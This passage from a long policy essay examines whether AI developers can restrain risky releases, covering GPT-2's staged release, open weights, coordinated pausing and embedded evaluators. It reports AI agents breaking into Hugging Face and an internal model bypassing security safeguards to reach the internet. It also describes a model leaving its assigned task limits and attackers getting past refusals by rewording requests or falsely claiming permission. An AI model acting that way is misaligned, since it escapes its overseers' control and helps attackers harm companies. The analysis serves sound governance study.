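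| Horsepox | Skilled virologists | Any willing journal | A possible vaccine | Hard before publication | One group went ahead |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Funders | Drugs from mirror molecules | Fairly easy while it needs a large project | No known attempt |

Gatekeepers seem to have mattered more than a small number of actors. The 1939 pact failed even though it involved only a few laboratories, while the 1974 moratorium held with many more. The Americans controlled publication in 1940 because a few editors handled nearly all the papers and agreed to consult the same committee. Szilard's pact and the horsepox critics had no such central control.

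Money probably also mattered, although its effect can't be separated from that of timing in these cases. Restraint held when little money was at stake, and it failed when Joliot needed funds for nuclear power and Tonix wanted a vaccine. But few companies were involved in recombinant DNA partly because the scientists acted early. The table has only six rows, and scientists chose which dangers to take up, so any general rule drawn from it is uncertain.

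What people agree to give up also matters. A promise not to experiment is harder to check than a promise not to publish, which needs little enforcement because everyone sees the forbidden paper as soon as it appears. The biologists and flu researchers promised not to experiment, but only for a limited time, and scientists who expected to publish later had little use for a secret result.

### Which of these conditions does frontier AI share?

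Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time. Only a few companies can build them, just as only a few laboratories could study fission in 1939, and a public release is as easy to see as a published paper. Training also takes large data centers, which are harder to hide than a flask of virus. Some of the people who build these systems also warn about them, as some of the researchers working toward mirror life did.

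In other respects AI looks more like the horsepox case. A company that wants to release a model doesn't need to persuade a journal, and its money comes from customers and from investors who expect a return. The commercial stakes are far larger than in any of the earlier cases, and they arrived too early for the field to agree on rules first, as the biologists did in 1975.

Breit could protect the credit of physicists who withheld their papers by date-stamping them. A date stamp wouldn't compensate an AI company for holding back a product, because proof that it built the system first doesn't replace lost sales. Szilard's idea of paying people for their restraint comes closer to meeting that need, but the sums would be enormous.

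A breach is also harder to define in AI. A living mirror bacterium would be easy to recognize, but a model gains dangerous capabilities gradually, and developers may dispute whether they amount to a breach. Much of the risk can arise before release, inside a company, where outsiders see about as little as they would in a closed virus laboratory.

The kind of emergency that united American physicists is a poor model too. Fear of Germany persuaded them to keep secrets, but it also persuaded Rotblat and many others to work on the bomb. Fear of a rival country could likewise make AI developers both guard their methods more closely and build faster.

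Perhaps the most important condition AI developers lack is a way to end a pause. Biologists could return to work in 1975 because they had agreed on physical and biological containment that seemed to match the hazards. AI developers have no safety theory they can use to determine which precautions would be enough, so a pause with no agreed end would be much harder on them than the seven-month pause was on Berg and his colleagues. Developers who want a similar moratorium should settle, before it begins, what evidence would end it and who would judge that evidence.

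## Has restraint held when AI developers withheld models or results?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs about almost anything. It withheld the full version for fear that people would use the model to produce spam, misleading news and fake social media posts. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, so withholding it would at best give the field time to discuss what to do about stronger ones.

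### GPT-2 and its copies

GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). According to its six-month review, OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February, the one with 355 million in May and the one with 774 million in August. Between releases, it watched for misuse and asked outside researchers to study the risks. It kept the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, private.

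Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to reproduce that version in the spring. He had never worked with this kind of model before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimates that he spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it. Google provided most of the computing power for free. He announced that he would publish his copy on July 1 unless someone convinced him not to.

Many people wrote to Leahy, and a good number supported publication. Staff at OpenAI talked with him for an hour without changing his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) then persuaded him not to publish, arguing that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model and that the field needed a habit of respecting safety concerns before then. Leahy kept his copy private but stood by most of his original arguments, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues call complying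 in action and defying in thought.

Leahy gave up little by withholding his model, because it was a poor copy of OpenAI's. His *Addendum* reports scores of 43.8, 109.5 and 202.3 for his model on three standard tests, compared with 18.7, 8.6 and 36.5 for OpenAI's (lower is better). He thought his model was probably no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, but he still withheld it, partly because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better model.

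The company Hugging Face also decided not to release the large GPT-2, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of a similar model, Grover. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published the largest version. If six groups each had an independent 10% chance of publishing, there would be a 47% chance that at least one would publish. Six months without a release is therefore modest evidence that these groups were reluctant to publish.

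Then a team at Brown University published a replica. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that two master's students with no experience in language modeling did much of the work, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The team reasoned that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that it was not. They also thought that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

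The Brown team was right that many people could copy GPT-2, but several groups had already done so and chosen not to publish. The ability to copy the model was therefore a poor guide to whether others would publish if the Brown team also waited. Joliot made the same inference from ability in 1939, when he expected somebody else to publish if he didn't.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on November 5, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI wanted to complete its staged release as a test case for later developers, and it thought the largest model posed little more risk than the one before it. OpenAI had withheld the full model for about nine months, although an outsider broke the restraint after about six.

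### Was GPT-2 dangerous?

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but said it couldn't be aware of every threat. GPT-2 could be used for harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

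OpenAI gathered this evidence before it released the full model, so the evidence doesn't cover the effects of that release. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, describes the replication as proof that a skilled bad actor could have rebuilt GPT-2, but this doesn't show that one did. On this evidence, OpenAI probably overestimated the danger. The mistake did little harm, although some people called the episode a publicity stunt, and a false alarm can make the next warning less credible.

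The promised benefit to defenders was limited too. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred was machine-written, about five out of six flagged articles would be written by people. Publishing the detector also helped anyone who wanted to evade it.

### New habits of publication

Some safety researchers had adopted a stricter rule before GPT-2 appeared. In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning staff would keep results private unless they had a reason to share them. Such a rule prevents some harmful disclosures but also holds back useful results. MIRI reported two years later that this line of research had largely failed, and outsiders had seen too little of it to learn much from the failure.

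Leahy's choice in 2019 was sincere, but it did not bind his later projects or anyone else's, and his position kept changing. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open models similar to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. In 2021 he argued that safety researchers needed large models to study and that big companies already had them. Conjecture, which he co-founded in 2022, then adopted a written policy to keep results that might speed up AI development from spreading.

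The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, began working with OpenAI on publication norms in 2019. In 2021 it recommended that researchers state the possible harms of their work in their papers, that research leaders look for such harms early and praise staff who find them, and that conferences review the risks separately from the science. These steps make it more likely that somebody notices a danger, but each laboratory still decides for itself what to publish.

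The most widely adopted practice was to sell access to a model while keeping its weights (its trained parameters) private, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. Customers send requests to the company's computers, so the company can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. The practice probably lasted because it also brings in money. Keeping weights private protects a company's own business, whereas Szilard had to ask physicists to give something up.

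Controlled access doesn't stop every determined user. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Legitimate security testers make the same requests, so attackers are hard for a model to distinguish from them.

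### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Researchers disagree about whether to publish safety methods that also make AI more useful. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies later used it to turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

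Critics say that publishing the method sped up the AI race. Paul Christiano, one of its developers, argued in 2023 that the effect was modest, because companies would have found other ways to make their models useful. He also argued that better safety methods build on this one. Neither side can check what would have happened without the paper.

Researchers also disagree about whether to publish work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Understanding why one design works may help researchers build a better one. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan favored publishing most such work, except results that look unusually helpful for advancing capabilities.

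Publishing by default seems right for most safety work, because a safety method protects people only if whoever builds the dangerous system knows about it. If five laboratories each keep their best safeguard secret, the most optimistic one will launch with only its own. Exceptions are hard to judge, because an author has to estimate both how much a result would improve safety and what else it could be used for, and an author who is proud of the result has a motive to underrate its other uses. A reviewer who works on capabilities at another organization would be a useful check, if the author can find one who will keep the result confidential.

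### The argument over open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone download, run and change the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this from open-source AI in the strict sense, which also requires publishing the training data and code. The distinction matters little for the unilateralist's curse, since the developer permanently gives up control in both cases.

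Open-weight models have considerable benefits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). An organization can run an open model on its own computers without sharing private data, adapt it to its own needs, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, is possible only with access to the weights. Such outside scrutiny can correct an overconfident developer's errors.

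In July 2026, safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues from this in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stopped one attack could stop millions more. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a criminal gang can.

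Research published in October supports the critic. Software developers often publish a security fix in their public code before users receive the update, which lets attackers learn from the fix while users are still vulnerable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, but many other organizations update slowly.

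The strongest objection to open weights is that nobody can reverse their release. AISI points out that users can remove a model's safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them. When its testers tried open models on hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times.

Because a release can't be undone, a developer has reason to wait when the danger is uncertain and testing is likely to resolve it. That reason is weaker if the developer has already learned most of what testing can reveal, or if another open model could be used to do the same harm.

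### How each release can justify the next

That last condition has become a common defense of new releases. A developer estimates marginal risk, the harm a new model would add beyond what existing models already make possible, and releases the model if that risk is small. OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-2. Readers had rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version's writing at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. The full model therefore added only 0.19 over the 774-million version, which was already public, but 0.84 over the 355-million version, more than four times as much.

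The reasoning is sound for a single decision, because withholding a model prevents no harm if people can do the same harm without it, but it can fail badly over many decisions. Suppose developers accept any release that adds no more than one unit of expected harm, and each new model adds 0.9. They would accept every release, and after ten releases the total would be nine units, which they might have rejected as a single step. Harm can accumulate faster with several developers, since each treats the others' latest models as given.

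The result also depends on which existing models a developer chooses for comparison. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a deeplearning.ai article, gives Z.ai's own scores on ExploitBench, a test of models' ability to turn software flaws into working attacks.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | Open |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | Open |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Open after a delay |
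| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | Closed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% | Closed |

GLM-5.3 seems to add nothing over the best closed model, but it scored 22 points higher than the best open model in the comparison. Open models are the better baseline for judging misuse, because an attacker can run them without a company watching. A closed model belongs in that baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards, as the hacker in Addis Ababa did.

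Developers could guard against this accumulation of risk by reporting two figures for each release: the risk it adds beyond today's models and the total risk added since a fixed date. A limit on the total would eventually stop a long series of small steps. It might also block a release that added no risk, so someone who doesn't work for the developer should be able to grant exceptions.

### How long does withholding a model delay its spread?

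Withholding a model delays harm until another developer is able and willing to release something similar. Suppose five rivals will each match the model at a random point within the next year. If all of them would release immediately, there is an 87% chance that at least one does so within four months. If each has only a one in five chance of being willing to release, the chance of a release in that time falls to 29%. The length of the delay therefore depends on rivals' willingness to release as well as their technical ability.

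Nobody directly measures developers' willingness to publish. The nearest substitute is how far open models trail closed ones, since the developers of open models have shown that they will publish. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many tests of general ability. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the lag.

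AISI compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, with that of earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. In a separate study using 291 tasks, Lyptus Research found that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder.

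| Measurement | Date | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI's gap for hacking, however, narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the hacking gap has widened again. The AI newsletter Interconnects adds that standardized tests leave out the software that companies build around their models, which may matter a great deal in practice. All the estimates fall between three and ten months.

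Price also affects how far a capability spreads. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make some 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help a lot with a step the model sometimes gets right, though not with one it can't do at all.

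A few months help only if defenders use them to fix flaws. If they fixed a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, they would have fixed 20% after one month, 59% after four, and 79% after seven.

Uren thinks that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on better security. He is probably right about the long run, but better security takes time to build, and withholding a model is one way to get that time. In the same newsletter, he defends police operations against criminal networks, even though the networks recover within months, because the disruption still raises the criminals' costs. That argument also supports delaying a model's release.

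### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to make it generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. According to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

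Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive work only. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort, called Project Glasswing. The company said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Willison, a software developer with no access to the model, found the risks credible and thought giving defenders extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

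Anthropic made this decision alone, using mostly its own evidence, and it had a commercial interest in making its model seem extraordinarily powerful. But AISI's tests support Anthropic's account. In one of them, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. It passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.5's release to April 23, with access through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI was therefore selling a model of similar ability while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview.

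The two models may not have been quite equal. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the models were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 37% of the time. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished a harder simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, which GPT-5.5 had failed. Neither simulation included active defenders, so success in them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

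OpenAI may not have meant to undo Anthropic's restraint. It released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and monitoring, which it may have thought good enough. It may also have had little chance to plan around the model's hacking ability. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't avoid them just by leaving hacking out of its training, and every company that improves its models will face the same decision soon after the first one does.

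AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* (2026) attributes to Anthropic an estimate that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. If Anthropic did say that, it was badly wrong about OpenAI but may have been closer about open models. In July the best open models did only about as well as closed models from the previous November and February, and CAISI, the US government's testing center, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A gap of six or seven months would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview at about October or November 2026, though AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

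Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed the sale of such a model by weeks, until a rival model went on sale with monitoring, and probably delayed unsupervised use by at least several months. The longer delay matters more for preventing the worst misuse.

### A two-week delay and two OpenAI decisions

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access and tested its safeguards. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people used or changed the model once the weights were published. By October, Epoch AI was describing GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model for hacking.

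Z.ai trained the model specifically to find flaws, but its score on ExploitBench also more than doubled as a side effect, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to fix some serious flaws that partners already know about, but it gives a hospital or a small company very little time. If defenders fixed a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, they would fix about a tenth in two weeks.

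The delay still suggests that the norm has spread a little, because an open-weight developer in another country publicly accepted that hacking ability was a reason to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic went further by requiring organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to the same article. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models of this strength would significantly increase the threat. He was criticizing a competitor, and his own company's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, but his warning could still be correct.

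Tests of Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, were more reassuring. In July, American and British government testers gave it 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never managed the most severe kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. But GLM-5.3 was well ahead of Kimi K3 in Z.ai's tests, and the Firefox attacks came three months later, so the July result is weak evidence about the open models that followed.

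In September, OpenAI limited access to its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which it classified as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, while other customers would get a version that refuses advanced requests. This resembles Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview, except that OpenAI withheld some functions and sold the rest. A company loses much less revenue by withholding only some functions, so rivals are more likely to copy this approach, but it depends on the model still refusing when people reword their requests.

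OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the decision to OpenAI's own tests, in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks. Registering users wouldn't solve this, because the danger comes from what the model does without being asked. Rivals would need to know how OpenAI tested for this fault to tell whether their own models had it.

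## Can AI companies agree among themselves to hold back?

If one developer finds a dangerous capability in its model, rivals with similar models may have the same problem without knowing it. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a scheme in which all developers would stop for a while if one of them made such a discovery. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the scheme and examines whether it would be legal.

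### How coordinated pausing works

The scheme has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and stop the same kinds of work.
4. During the pause, researchers analyze the capability and put safeguards in place.
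5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose five developers have similar models with the same dangerous capability, and each developer's tests have a 30% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent and each developer acts only on its own test results, there is an 83% chance that at least one continues. Under coordinated pausing, all five stop if any developer's tests detect the capability, so the chance that they continue is about 0.2%.

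The drawback is more false alarms. If each developer's tests wrongly flag a harmless model 5% of the time, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five raises a false alarm and stops everybody. This resembles the spoiler case, although a pause that ends after an investigation does much less damage than a permanent veto.

These figures assume that the developers use different tests. If all five ran the same test and always got the same result, they would miss the capability 30% of the time with or without the scheme. The figures also assume that everyone takes part. If one developer stayed out, acted only on its own tests and didn't share the results, the chance that at least one developer carried on would rise from 0.2% to about 31%.

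Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the weakest, developers promise nothing and pause only because the public expects it. In a stronger version, they sign a contract to hire an outside tester, notify one another of failures and pause together. Alternatively, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all their models and tells the others when to stop. Finally, a government could legally require developers to pause.

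The contract and the auditor improve on public pressure because someone other than the developer judges whether a model has failed. An auditor could also warn rivals without revealing much about the failed model. But only the legal requirement covers a developer that refuses to sign anything.

All the versions share some weaknesses. A developer that tests thoroughly is more likely to find a problem and have to stop, so it has a reason to test less. Developers can also dispute whether their own models are "similar" to the one that failed, and the most optimistic developer is most likely to say its model is different. Deciding when to end the pause is harder still, because without a safety theory nobody can be sure which safeguards are enough, and companies losing money every week will press for a low threshold.

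### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI has long promised in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define such a project or what counts as close. OpenAI would presumably judge both, and a company that believes its own safety work is the best has little reason to decide that a rival deserves its help. The promise also covers only careful rivals and wouldn't restrain a reckless one, which is the main danger under the curse.

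The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, has a more modest aim. It funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement to share information among its members, but it has published few details of how this works. Sharing can reduce members' errors, but it doesn't commit any of them to pause. Felstead lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with neither xAI nor any Chinese developer among them.

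OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, each using its own internal evaluations. This is a good way to find errors that one company's tests would miss. However, the models were all already public, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them.

Some company policies make safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

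Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it dropped that pledge to avoid slowing development, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument against holding back alone. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, a careful company that holds back may prevent little harm and lose its influence over how the technology develops. But if every company reasons this way, the least cautious one determines what they all release.

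If the usual five developers each act only on their own judgment of a system worth −1, an average of 0.8 of them release it. If each also releases the system once any rival has, the chance of a first release is still 57.8%, but the other four then follow, which raises the average to 2.9. Most of the developers that release the system in this case had correctly judged it harmful.

Loosening safeguards to match a rival matters less if the first release does nearly all the damage. It matters a great deal if each company's system could cause a separate disaster, or if the stricter companies' safeguards could have kept customers safe. An outside assessor could limit the harm by checking, before a company loosened its safeguards, that the rival's system was as dangerous and as poorly protected as the company claimed.

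A pledge to pause only if others do has the opposite problem, because the pause may never begin. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, describes an earlier Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". If each of four rivals is independently 80% likely to agree, the chance that all four agree is only 41%. The chance that at least three agree is 82%, so a company that really wanted a pause could promise to join once three had agreed, though it would have to accept that one rival might keep going.

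### What 1,171 employees asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of competing companies jointly asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By late July, the request had 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

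The signatories were therefore asking for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. They were mainly worried about AI systems taking over AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Their personal comments show that they wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow the race, since none was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who isn't American, considered a US-backed effort essential to "the liberties of the free world".

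The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many signatories would support any particular pause. But Schulman also valued the statement because it created common knowledge, and this may be its most useful effect. Companies that would all prefer a joint pause will keep racing if each doubts that the others would join. Public signatures from senior people at several rivals give each company some reason to think the others would.

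### The separate pauses of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the essay's plan. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

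*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already supported having the ability to slow down, as Stephanie Chan of Google noted when she signed the July statement. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own.

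These companies gave up little by endorsing a slower pace, because they didn't commit to a date or a limit. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to going further. They also note that the leading companies could, in theory, slow their own work at any time.

OpenAI did so later in September. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

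On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

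Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, which it describes as experimental. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The aim is to keep people involved as AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

These measures seem to have slowed Anthropic down. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would halve its lead, though smaller-scale research continued and would recover some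 of the lost time.

Outsiders cannot directly check the delay, because only Anthropic knew its original schedule and decides when its safeguards are good enough. Tech Trenches raises this objection but also gives some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October 26 filing to investors, where a false statement could have had legal consequences.

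Neither company's pause bound anyone else. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google may have been right that they were safe, but one company's restraint does little if the others keep acting on their own judgment.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

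A pause is easier to trust if outsiders can see what the company is doing. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to its models and safety evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late, because serious risks can arise while the company is training the model or using it internally. A pre-release test could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and it reveals little about the company's monitoring and procedures.

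Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from the idea, but its reasoning is sound. A company can have good tests and still fail to act on the results, and an outsider who sees only the finished model won't find out.

Anthropic began giving this access to a METR team in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove some kinds of confidential information.

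Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the limits in more detail. The evaluators can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the architecture of the models. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much from a report, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. This protection is useful because it lets readers know when a reassuring report may be incomplete.

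METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is more commercial. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it may have more to lose than METR from a harsh report. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

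OpenAI had also promised to admit evaluators, but soon after METR's team arrived at Anthropic, Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had not yet presented a plan. By December the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought that the companies were making real progress but not giving the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

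Clubic reports that Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank examiner, who can call on a regulator's legal powers, METR can only publish what it finds. Publication may embarrass a company into changing course but can't force it to stop.

Embedded evaluation also doesn't yet share much evidence between developers. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. That separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it would also keep a warning from reaching a rival before METR published it. Coordinated pausing would require companies to let evaluators tell other developers at least that a model had failed a particular test.

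### Agreeing on where to stop

Companies that want to stop together need a common measure of how far each has advanced. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

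To calculate the logarithm of perplexity, testers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. They average the logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

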